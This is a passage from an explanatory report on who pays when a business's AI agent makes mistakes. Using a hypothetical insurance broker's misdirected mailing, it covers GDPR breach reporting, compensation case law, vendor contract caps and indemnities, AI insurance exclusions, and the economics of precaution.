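The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EDPB (2026) also adopted a common notification template on 10 June and consulted on it until 5 August.

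The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the package includes a new approach to reporting data incidents, and that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. If that definition is kept, misdirected emails that count as breaches now will still count, even if the duty to report them changes.

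The Council will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission in three-way talks called a trilogue, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In the Parliament, a joint committee draft report dates from June 2026, and members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The final text could therefore differ from the Commission's. Until a change becomes law, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold apply.

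Under the Commission's proposal, the broker would still have to report its mistake because of the 60 clients with health details, but it would have until noon on Friday. If none of the statements had contained health details, the broker might not have to report at all. The car insurance letter in the wrong envelope would no longer have to be reported to the authority. Companies would probably record most small misdirections only in their own files, assuming the duty to keep those records stays as it is.

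There is a reasonable case for this. An authority can do little about one letter sent to one stranger, and many such reports may distract it from serious breaches. The extra day would also help small businesses find out what went wrong before they report it.

But under the proposal, authorities would see fewer of the minor mistakes that agents make repeatedly. Suppose 300 businesses use the same vendor's agent, and at each one it sends two letters a month to the wrong person. That makes 7,200 mistakes a year, yet each business might correctly conclude that none of its own posed a high risk. Today some of them would report, and the authority might notice that they all named the same vendor. The proposal would also make it harder to catch a business that underestimates the risk. At present the authority can read a report of a moderate breach and order the business to inform the people affected.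 If the business didn't have to report the breach, the authority usually wouldn't know about it.

### The UK, Singapore and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR's notification rules when it left the EU, including the 72-hour deadline and the two thresholds. The maximum fines are £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, and £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. If the EU adopts the Commission's proposal and the UK doesn't follow, British businesses will have to report minor misdirections that their EU competitors won't have to.

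Singapore requires a business to report a breach to the PDPC if it affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm. The business has three calendar days to report after deciding that the breach meets this test. Bee Cheng Hiang's mailing affected enough people to meet it. The broker's mistake affected only 400 clients, so its duty to report would depend on whether the health and insurance details were among the types of data that Singapore's regulations treat as significantly harmful. A business that emailed one tenant's rent to a neighbour would usually not have to tell anyone.

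The United States has no general federal breach notification law, but every state has its own. These laws typically cover a name combined with particular data, such as a social security number, driving licence number or financial account login details. Some states add medical information, and many excuse a business from notifying if it concludes that harm is unlikely. A misdirected rent statement or a list of email addresses without passwords therefore often falls outside these laws.

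American health data has stricter protection under HIPAA, a federal law that covers healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. If a clinic's agent sends a patient's letter to a stranger, the clinic must treat this as a reportable breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It must tell the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. It can report breaches that affect fewer than 500 people to the government once a year. HIPAA does not cover an ordinary home insurance broker, even if the broker's statements mention a client's illness.

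HIPAA is clearer than the GDPR about unread logs. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a quick look at the agent's log would have revealed the mistake when it happened, a clinic that first opens the log months later may already have missed the 60-day deadline for giving notice.

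## What compensation can people get when their data goes to a stranger?

People who learn from a breach notice that a stranger has their data must make a claim to get compensation, usually under Article 82 of the European Union's GDPR. Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement of the regulation. Material damage includes financial loss, and non-material damage includes fear and humiliation. Article 82 can therefore cover purely financial loss and distress short of a psychiatric illness, both of which English negligence law mostly excludes.

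The claimant must show that the GDPR was infringed and that the infringement caused them damage. A controller is liable for damage from any unlawful processing in which it is involved. A processor, such as the broker's vendor, is liable only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. *Article 82 right to compensation and liability*, a guide to the regulation, explains that if both are responsible, each is liable for the whole amount. The broker's clients could therefore claim everything from the broker, which would then have to recover the vendor's share.

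The client with the uninsured €9,000 loss might also claim under Article 82 by arguing that the wrong expiry date infringed the accuracy principle. The client would not have to prove that the broker was careless, because courts presume the controller was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

### Does a mistake break the law?

In *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a customer bought a household appliance on credit from a German electronics shop. Staff gave the appliance and the contract papers to another customer who had jumped the queue. The papers contained the buyer's name, address, employer, income and bank details. An employee got everything back within half an hour. The shop offered the buyer free delivery, but he thought this was not enough and sued.

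The Court of Justice held that the mix-up did not by itself prove that the shop's security was inadequate, because controllers have to reduce the risk of breaches, not prevent every one. But the shop had to prove that its security was adequate. The broker would struggle to prove that about its own security, since all its attachments were wrong.

Claimants may not need to show that a company's security was inadequate. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an employee of a German bank mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to one of the applicant's former colleagues. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the disclosure itself unlawful, in particular because the applicant had not consented to it. On that view, even a business with excellent security infringes the GDPR when its agent emails a client's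 data to a stranger, and it must pay for any damage unless it can prove that it was not responsible. The EU court did not have to decide this point.

### Can a business blame its agent?

The closest EU ruling concerns mistakes by employees. The German legal publisher juris kept sending marketing to a lawyer who had withdrawn his consent. Lambert (2026), in *Art 82 (1) GDPR*, recounts that juris blamed isolated slips by its employees and said that preventing them all would be too expensive. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that a company can't escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority made a mistake. The company has to make sure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. If it could escape liability by blaming them, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

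The ruling doesn't directly cover software, because it concerns people acting under the controller's authority and an agent is not a person. But its reasoning applies well to agents, because a deployer chooses its agent, instructs it and decides what data it can reach. If blaming the agent were enough to escape liability, a business could avoid Article 82 by replacing its clerks with software, which would undermine compensation even more than the excuse the court rejected. On this reading, Article 82 avoids the gap that agents create in English vicarious liability.

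Deployers might have a better argument when they could not have detected the fault. Suppose the vendor installs a faulty update overnight, and the broker has tested the previous version and still checks a sample of every mailing. The broker could argue that it did everything it reasonably could. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, a controller is exempt only if it proves that no failure of its own caused the damage. In *Data protection breach* (2024), the German law firm Heuking notes that the court did not specify what an employer must do to qualify, and predicts that exemptions will remain very rare. Even if the broker succeeded, its clients might still be able to claim from the vendor, since processors have security duties too.

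### When does worry count as damage?

Most people whose data goes astray lose no money, so their claims depend on what they felt. A German tax consultancy, PS GbR, sent two clients' tax return to their old address. The clients recovered the envelope, but some of the documents were missing. *Construction of art 82 (1) GDPR* (Lambert, 2026) lists bank details, religion and disability status among the missing information. The clients could not show that anyone had read it, but they claimed €15,000.

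The Court of Justice held in 2024 that fear of disclosure can entitle a claimant to compensation, even if they can't show that a disclosure took place. The claimant must prove both the fear and its negative consequences. But in the electronics shop case, it was established that the queue-jumper had not become aware of the buyer's data, so the buyer's fear that someone might have copied the papers was hypothetical and did not entitle him to compensation.

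The bank's job applicant had a stronger case because the recipient had read the message, knew him and worked in the same field. He worried that this person might pass on his salary expectations or use them to compete with him for a job. The Court of Justice held that fear and annoyance can count as damage, even though they are part of everyday life, if the claimant shows that they result from the infringement. The damage does not have to be serious, but if it is slight, a national court may award a very small sum, or accept an apology where national law allows it, as long as the sum or apology fully compensates the person. The amount does not depend on how badly the company behaved.

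### Police pensions in England

The closest English case involved software that used the wrong addresses. Equiniti, the trading name of Paymaster, administered Sussex Police's pension scheme. In August 2019 it posted more than 750 pension statements to old addresses, although the police had supplied the new ones. The statements included dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. Slaughter and May's *Beyond cyber* (2025) notes that the new addresses were in the database but the system printed the old ones, so this was not a straightforward case of human error.

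A group of 474 current and former officers sued. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), only 14 had evidence that somebody had opened the envelope, and in 12 of those cases it was a relative or colleague. The High Court let those 14 claims continue and struck out the rest.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2025. It held that sending a letter to the wrong address can infringe the GDPR even if nobody reads it, and that English law has no minimum level of seriousness for data protection claims. But an officer's fear must have been reasonable, given what he or she knew at the time. The judges thought that few people would open an envelope marked "Private and Confidential" and addressed to someone else, and that few of those who did would misuse the contents. They sent the claims back to the High Court, where each officer has to show a specific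 reason to worry. One officer has a fairly good reason, because his statement went to a house owned by his former partner's parents, and he feared what the former partner might do with details of his income.

The broker's clients are in a better position than most of the officers. Each recipient got an email addressed to them, with an attachment they would expect to be their own, so they had good reason to open it. A client might still have to show why it was worrying that a stranger knew their address and premium. The 60 clients whose statements contain health details would find this much easier to show.

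Equiniti has appealed on the question of seriousness. The UK Supreme Court heard the appeal on 7 and 8 October 2026, according to its case page, *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited*. It had not published a judgment by late November, more than seven years after the letters went out, so the courts are still deciding which officers can claim.

### Irish letters and American files

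Irish Life, an insurer, sent six letters containing Patrick Dillon's personal and financial data to a third party over twelve years, according to Legal-Island's *Dillon v Irish Life Assurance Plc [2025]*. He claimed for distress, upset, anxiety and inconvenience. McCann FitzGerald's *Data Protection Actions and PIAB* explains that two lower courts treated this as a personal injury claim, which he could not bring without authorisation from a state board that assesses injuries. The Irish Supreme Court disagreed in 2025, so people with claims like his can now go straight to court. But the court warned that they can't expect "anything other than very, very modest awards", as Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court settles key question about data breach claims* reports.

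American federal courts require "concrete harm" before they will hear a claim for damages. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could sue, because their harm resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court for the false alerts in their files, because TransUnion had not sent them to anyone. The jury had awarded each person about $7,300, mostly in punitive damages, which Article 82 of the GDPR does not allow.

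Under this approach, if a lender's agent marks a repaid debt as unpaid, the borrower may have no federal claim until the lender shares the record. A misdirected message has left the company, but the majority suggested in a footnote that claimants may also need evidence that someone read it. The comparison with defamation also works poorly for true information, such as the details of a client's illness, because defamation concerns false statements. The nearest traditional claim, for publicising private facts, usually requires wider publicity than a letter to one stranger.

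An American claimant also needs a law that gives them a right to compensation. Ramirez relied on a statute about credit reports, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on concrete harm, and some state laws are more generous. California's privacy law, for instance, allows people to claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, after certain breaches caused by poor security. But it generally covers only larger businesses, so a broker with 400 clients would probably be too small.

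### How much do courts award?

The GDPR leaves the calculation to national courts, so there is no standard European award for a misdirected letter. In the bank case, the first German court awarded the job applicant €1,000, but the appeal court overturned the award because it did not consider humiliation to be damage. The EU ruling undermines that reasoning but does not set a figure. The Court of Appeal cites *Driver v Crown Prosecution Service* (2022), in which an English judge awarded £250 for "a very modest degree of distress".

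Two other cases give a rough range, though neither involved a misdirected message. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be enough for a Facebook user who had lost control of their data but suffered no further harm. In *Kaminski v Ballymaguire Foods* (2023), an Irish court awarded €2,000 to a food factory supervisor whose employer had shown colleagues CCTV footage of him.

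Much larger awards require much worse consequences. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes a claim against the European Commission over a disclosure by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. The claimant had lost the offer of a professorship and had medical evidence of harm to their health. One of the broker's clients might have a similar claim if the person who received their statement happened to be their employer, but this is very unlikely.

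Claimants often ask for more than these cases suggest they will get. The officers' lawyers first sought £2,000 per officer for misuse of private information, plus about £1,065 to £2,606 under data protection law. Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal ruling gives renewed hope for data breach claims* reports that the officers' barrister later valued a typical claim at £1,250 to £1,500 in total.

### What could the broker's 400 clients recover?

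Any estimate depends on assumptions that nobody has tested for a case like this. Suppose a court would award €1,000 to each of the 60 clients whose health details went to a stranger, and €250 to each of the other 340. The first figure matches the original award against the bank, and the second is slightly below the award in *Driver*. If every client suffered enough harm to justify these awards, the total would be €145,000.

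In the police case, only 37 of the officers, about 5%, took up an offer of free fraud protection, but about 63% joined the lawsuit. The share of the broker's clients who would claim is probably closer to the lower figure, because the officers shared an employer and could easily find one another, while a client of the broker knows at most whose statement they received. The table assumes that half of those who claim can prove their damage.

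| Scenario | Clients who succeed | Broker pays | Harm left with clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% claim | 10 | €3,600 | €141,400 (97.5%) |
| 63% join a group claim | 126 | €45,700 | €99,300 (68.5%) |
| 63% join, but courts reject claims without health details as trivial | 19 | €18,900 | €126,100 (87%) |
| Everyone claims and succeeds | 400 | €145,000 | None |

The first row is the most plausible unless a law firm organises the clients. It probably overstates the unpaid share somewhat, because people who are badly upset are more likely to claim than people who are not. Some clients may have suffered no harm, as 34 of the police claimants stated that they had not suffered "distress", though some of them described annoyance or stress. But €1,000 may be far too little for someone whose neighbours now know about their depression.

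If the broker owed the client with the uninsured loss €8,250 after deductions, that client would receive more than twice as much as all ten successful privacy claimants together. These sums exclude legal fees, which in a group claim might cost the broker more than the compensation. Any fees the clients owe their own lawyers would reduce what they keep.

### Should courts hear such small claims?

Equiniti argued before the UK Supreme Court that trivial breaches should not lead to compensation, according to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*. *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes the fear that a ruling for the police officers in the case would bring a "raft" of claims over trivial breaches.

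The cost of these claims is a reasonable concern. The 432 claims before the Court of Appeal were worth £1,250 each, or £540,000 in total, and the individual statements of case filled 2,696 pages. In an earlier case, an Advocate General, who advises the EU Court of Justice, had argued that compensating people for mere upset is inefficient and hard to distinguish from compensating people who have suffered no damage. He added that people without a right to compensation still have other protection. They can, for example, complain to a regulator, though the ICO took no further action over the pension statements.

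The argument for hearing small claims is that a small loss is still a loss. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier judge's remark that striking out a claim for a £50 debt just because of its size would be "an affront to justice". A minimum level of seriousness also applies to each person separately, which suits a single misdirected letter better than an automated mailing. In the broker case, it could exclude 340 people whose harm totals €85,000 on the figures above, more than the €60,000 suffered by the clients with health details.

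A threshold would also probably not save much work, because a judge would still have to read each claimant's account to decide whether the harm was serious enough. The requirement that a claimant's fear be reasonable already rules out many weak claims. A cheaper procedure might help more. The Court of Appeal thought that claims like the officers' would suit the small claims track, a simplified procedure in the county courts, once the courts had settled the questions of principle.

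The broker could avoid all this by offering its clients money when it tells them about the mistake. Paying each of them €100 would cost €40,000. If it expects only 5% to claim, waiting for claims would cost it about €3,600 in compensation, so it has little financial reason to make the offer.

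## Can the business pass the cost to its vendor, insurer or employee?

The insurance broker would probably have to pay about €11,850 in compensation: €8,250 to the client with the uninsured loss and €3,600 to the few people who succeed with a privacy claim. It can try to recover that money from the vendor, its own insurer or, in theory, the employee who gave the agent its instruction.

### What vendors promise

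Large suppliers make the customer responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions its agentic features take and the content those features share on the customer's behalf. Customers must also supervise the agent, including by reviewing its communications. Microsoft's terms from August 2026 make the customer responsible for the "design, development and use" of any agent the customer builds with Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes a 15 November revision of those terms as a clarification.

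Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer decides where human review is appropriate. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that their output is "accurate, complete or error-free". A business that wants to recover its money from a supplier therefore has to find a promise that the supplier broke. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. That promise would help a customer if the documentation stated, for example, that a mailing tool attaches each file to the email for the recipient in the same row, but less if it only explained how to turn the tool on.

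Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) contains a more useful promise, that its AI features will process customer data only according to the customer's documented instructions. If a business asked for each client to get their own statement and the agent sent them someone else's, the business could argue that Salesforce broke this promise. But Salesforce's promise to guard against unauthorised disclosure excludes disclosures by the customer or its users. Salesforce could reply that the customer disclosed the data, because the agent sent the emails on the customer's behalf.

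### Caps and excluded losses

Even a business that proves its vendor broke a promise may recover little. Anthropic limits its liability to the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar limit, and *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by the contract-tracking website ConductAtlas, indicates that the limit is still twelve months' payments. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's limit is the higher of twelve months' fees or $500.

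These caps on vendors' liability depend on the price of the agent rather than the harm it can do. A business that pays €20 a month for an agent could recover at most €240 under a cap of twelve months' fees, even if the agent has access to the records of 10,000 customers. As agents get cheaper, their vendors will owe less for the same mistake.

A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model has the same problem. Suppose a fault in the model affects 200 businesses, and each has a valid claim against the vendor for €6,000. The vendor owes €1.2 million, but if it pays the model developer €300,000 a year and the developer's liability is capped at twelve months' fees, it can recover at most €300,000.

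Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and goodwill. If ten clients leave the broker because of the mailing, a vendor with similar terms would not have to replace the lost commission. Compensation the broker pays its clients is probably a direct loss under English law, because it follows naturally from sending people the wrong documents, but a vendor might dispute this.

Some liability caps have exceptions. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes OpenAI's January 2026 terms, which lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. An ordinary software fault would seldom qualify as either. Under the 2025 version, the customer could claim for indirect losses if OpenAI breached its security commitments, but the cap still applied.

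### Who indemnifies whom?

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all indemnify business customers, on certain conditions, against claims that the AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property. None of the three extends that indemnity to an agent's wrong actions. The supplier might therefore pay a photographer whose picture the broker's agent copied into a newsletter, but the broker would have to deal with the claim on its own if the agent emailed a client's medical history to a stranger.

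This distinction makes some sense because the model developer chooses the training data, which is behind many copyright claims, while the deployer chooses which clients' records the agent can reach. But it is harder to justify when the vendor's own code attaches the wrong file to an email.

Some indemnities require the customer to protect the vendor. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to make a customer cover third-party claims related to the customer's content or to an application the customer had built. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to data they supplied, except to the extent that the claims arise from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement. Neither company applies its liability cap to these indemnities. If an outsider sues the model developer directly and wins, the developer could therefore recover the money from its customer.

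Microsoft goes further for what it calls high-risk use, where a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer has to indemnify Microsoft without limit, even against claims that Microsoft was negligent. A clinic whose agent records the wrong dose might have to pay both the patient and Microsoft's lawyers.

### The cap does not reduce what the client can claim

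The broker's clients never agreed to the vendor's terms, so the €6,000 cap does not limit their claims against the broker or any direct claim they have against the vendor.

For data protection claims, Article 82(5) of the GDPR lets a controller that has paid full compensation, here the broker, recover from another company the part that matches that company's share of responsibility for the damage. If a court held the vendor and the broker equally responsible for the shifted attachments, the vendor would owe the broker €1,800 of the €3,600.

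The broker can recover money from the vendor only if the vendor is itself liable under Article 82. That seems likely, because sending clients other people's statements went against the broker's instructions. If the broker settles a €250 claim for €100, though, the vendor could argue that the broker hasn't paid the "full compensation" that Article 82 requires before it can recover anything. The GDPR doesn't specify whether a contract can limit this right to recover. Anthropic's terms cap its liability for every kind of legal claim, as far as the law allows, and a vendor with similar terms would try to rely on its cap.

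Other compensation depends on national rules. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a company that has paid for damage recover a fair share from anyone else liable for the same damage. The broker could recover any of the €8,250 this way only if the vendor were also liable to the uninsured client, which is doubtful because the client's negligence claim against the vendor is weak. The broker would probably have to rely on its contract instead, and the cap would apply to that claim.

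### When can a business get round the cap?

The English rule that disclaimers must be reasonable also applies to many liability caps in standard contracts between businesses. In judging a cap, courts consider the parties' bargaining power, the supplier's resources and whether the supplier could have bought insurance. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1996, the computer company ICL had supplied St Albans council with software that overstated how many people would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000, although ICL had £50 million of insurance, and the courts held that the cap was unreasonable.

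Five years later, the same court upheld a cap equal to the price Watford Electronics had paid for software. Watford was an experienced business that had negotiated over the terms and used similar ones with its own customers. If the small broker had to accept the vendor's terms as they were, its position looks more like the council's. But a court might think that a broker especially should have understood the risk and insured against it.

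A British business that buys directly from Anthropic may not be able to use the English rules, because Irish law governs Anthropic's terms for customers in the UK and the European Economic Area. Those customers must take disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin, while other customers have to go to San Francisco. Arbitration and lawyers could easily cost more than €6,000, so a small customer may have little reason to pursue even a good claim.

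State of AI cites a March 2025 analysis by the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. State of AI's figures may be out of date, because it lists a lower cap for Anthropic than the one in Anthropic's current terms. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a broker with 400 clients probably can't.

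### Which insurance policy covers the mistake?

Businesses usually buy separate policies for separate kinds of loss, and an agent's mistake can fall outside all of them. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and attacks. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers mistakes in professional work. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. The table shows what each policy usually covers if it has no AI exclusion.

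| The agent's mistake | Cyber | Professional indemnity | General liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a client's statement to a stranger | Usually, including the cost of notices and lawyers | Sometimes, if it happened during professional work | Rarely, as many policies exclude leaks of personal data |
| Gives a client the wrong expiry date | Rarely | Usually | No, because the loss is purely financial |
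| Pays the wrong supplier from the business's own account | Rarely, as cover for payments mostly concerns fraud | No, because nobody else has lost money | No |
| Falsely tells a supplier that a café doesn't pay its bills | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often in the US, where many policies cover defamation |

A wrong payment is the hardest mistake to insure, but it is often the easiest to reverse because the recipient generally has to return the money. OpenAI makes its customers responsible for their agents' transactions and tells them to raise errors promptly with the bank or payment provider. If the recipient has gone bankrupt, the business will probably bear the loss.

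The broker is better protected than most small businesses because EU law requires insurance brokers to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. The 2016 directive set the minimum at €1.25 million per claim, and the EU has since raised it. A shop or a letting agency may have no such insurance.

Even an insured business normally has to pay the first part of a claim itself, called the deductible or excess. If the deductible is €5,000, the insurer pays nothing towards a single €250 privacy award. Many liability policies also forbid the business from admitting liability or settling without the insurer's consent. The broker can tell its clients what happened, as the GDPR requires, but it should ask its insurer before offering each of them €100.

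### The new exclusions for AI

Most older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an agent's mistakes by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Fenwick, an American law firm, compares this to the early years of cyber risk, which insurers first covered silently, then excluded from ordinary policies and covered separately. It finds that insurers are adding AI exclusions more often than AI cover.

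In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. That last category includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 48 removes cover for that category only, and CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

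Workplace agents almost certainly fall within these exclusions. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. An American wholesaler whose agent defamed a café could lose its coverage under either of the first two exclusions. The exclusions would matter little to a broker facing claims like those in the example, because general liability insurance probably would not have covered those claims anyway.

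An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 would matter much more to the broker. It applies to several types of policy, including E&O, and removes cover for the use of AI, for communications created with AI, and for failing to notice AI-generated content from somebody else. Under it, the broker would have no cover for either the attachments or the expiry dates. In the EU, a broker with such a policy might also struggle to show that it had the professional cover the law requires.

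It is not yet clear how many businesses these exclusions affect. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the ISO wording but told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects most types of policy to get some kind of AI exclusion quickly. But she thinks some insurers will hold back because broad exclusions would make their policies hard to sell, and others will cover AI for an extra premium. There was no leading court case on the exclusions when she spoke. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use them.

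Insurers seem to worry more about lawsuits over issues such as intellectual property and privacy than about ordinary office errors. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases, and a category that included privacy violations made up about 10%. McMullin says most of the litigation has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. A broad exclusion written with those lawsuits in mind would still apply to a misdirected insurance statement.

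### Policies written for AI errors

Some insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers claims by customers and other third parties harmed by an underperforming AI tool. The insurer assesses the tool first, and pays only if it later performs worse than expected.

That condition leaves out many honest mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly when the insurer assesses it. The policy might pay if accuracy later falls to 85%. But if accuracy stays at 95%, the policy doesn't cover the one answer in twenty that is wrong, because the chatbot is performing as expected. In the broker case, the shifted attachments would probably count as a failure, because every one was wrong. The wrong expiry dates affected about 6% of clients. If the insurer had expected an error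 rate like that, the policy might not cover the claim from the client with the largest loss.

### Can the employer make the employee pay?

The employee who told the agent to send the renewal statements probably did nothing wrong. If the instruction was clear and the agent misapplied it, the broker has no basis for a claim against the employee. The broker might have a claim if the employee skipped a check the broker required, or approved the mailing without opening a single attachment.

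English law allows an employer, in principle, to recover from a careless employee the compensation it paid to the person harmed. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had carelessly reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, then sued the driver in the company's name and won. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or deliberately misbehaved.

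Other countries limit employees' liability by law. In Austria, an employee owes nothing for an excusable slip, and a court can reduce or waive the damages for ordinary carelessness. German courts generally excuse slight carelessness, divide the loss for moderate carelessness, and hold employees fully liable only for more serious failures. Overlooking a wrong attachment on a busy morning would usually fall into one of the milder categories.

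Even where the law lets an employer claim against an employee, few employers would gain much by doing so. The employee may not have €11,850, and colleagues who see the broker sue will be slower to report the next mistake. An employer can give a warning or more training, and in serious cases dismiss the person, but none of this recovers money. Dismissal for a single honest mistake may be unfair under employment law.

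An employer can also weaken its case against an employee by giving staff no proper way to catch the error. Singapore's regulator criticised Bee Cheng Hiang and Asia Properties for each relying on one employee to be careful.

### The broker's final bill

The split depends on several assumptions:

- Privacy harm and claims match the most plausible estimate above, so the broker pays €3,600 of the €145,000.
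- The uninsured client proves a loss of €8,250, which leaves out the premium and deductible they would have paid anyway.
- The 30 hours of staff time cost €40 an hour, or €1,200.
- There is no fine, and nobody has legal fees.
- Where the broker has insurance, it covers both kinds of claim, with one deductible of €5,000 for the whole incident. It does not cover staff time.
- Where the vendor pays, it is responsible for half of the broker's costs, including staff time, up to the cap of €6,000. The insurer has first call on that money.
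- The employee pays nothing.

| Scenario | Clients bear | Broker bears | Vendor bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, vendor pays nothing | €141,400 | €13,050 | €0 | €0 |
| No insurance, vendor pays up to its cap | €141,400 | €7,050 | €6,000 | €0 |
| Insurance, vendor pays nothing | €141,400 | €6,200 | €0 | €6,850 |
| Insurance, vendor pays up to its cap | €141,400 | €6,200 | €6,000 | €850 |
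| 63% of clients join a group claim, no insurance, vendor pays up to its cap | €99,300 | €49,150 | €6,000 | €0 |
| 63% join, insurance, vendor pays nothing | €99,300 | €6,200 | €0 | €48,950 |

The third row is the most likely for a broker in the EU, because the broker has to carry professional cover and its insurer would probably not spend money on lawyers to recover at most €6,000 from the vendor. An insurer that pays a claim takes over the broker's rights against the vendor, but the same cap limits them. In this scenario the clients bear about 92% of the total loss of €154,450, the insurer 4% and the broker 4%. Nearly all of the clients' share is privacy harm that nobody successfully claims for, so the result depends heavily on how that harm is valued. If the harm were valued at a tenth as much and awards fell in proportion, the clients would still bear nearly 60% of the loss.

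When few clients claim, the vendor's cap makes little difference, reducing what the vendor owes from €6,525 to €6,000. In the group claim, the vendor's half would be €27,575 without the cap, so the cap saves it more than €21,000. An uninsured broker would have to pay that amount itself, and if it went bankrupt, its clients would have to claim alongside its other creditors. If an insured English broker went bankrupt, its clients could claim directly from the insurer under a 2010 statute.

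The insurer may recover its share by raising the broker's premium at the next renewal. If it charged an extra €1,000 a year for five years, the broker would pay back €5,000 of the €6,850.

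## Which liability rule would make businesses prevent these mistakes?

In economics, an externality is a cost that a business imposes on other people and does not pay. In the most likely version of the broker case, the clients bear about 92% of the loss, so most of the harm is an externality. A business in that position may skip a precaution that would save its clients far more than it costs.

### When is a check worth making?

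Suppose a business can add a recipient check, which compares the address and attachment of each outgoing email with the customer's file. The check costs €0.50 per email and cuts misdirection from 0.1% of emails to 0.01%. Each misdirected email costs outsiders €3,000. (All these figures are invented.)

Without the check, each email causes an expected €3.00 of harm, which is 0.1% of €3,000. With the check, it causes €0.30. The check is therefore worth making, because it prevents €2.70 of expected harm and costs €0.50. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general formula, in which the efficient level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss. Here the sum is €3.00 without the check and €0.80 with it.

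The business deploying the agent counts only the fraction of external harm that it ends up paying, called the internalised share. If that share is 10%, the €0.50 check saves the business only €0.27, so it skips the check. The check pays for itself only if the share is above about 18.5% (€0.50 divided by €2.70). In the broker case, the broker paid about 2.5% of the privacy harm when few clients claimed, and about 31.5% when most of them joined a group claim. A business would skip the check at the first share and make it at the second.

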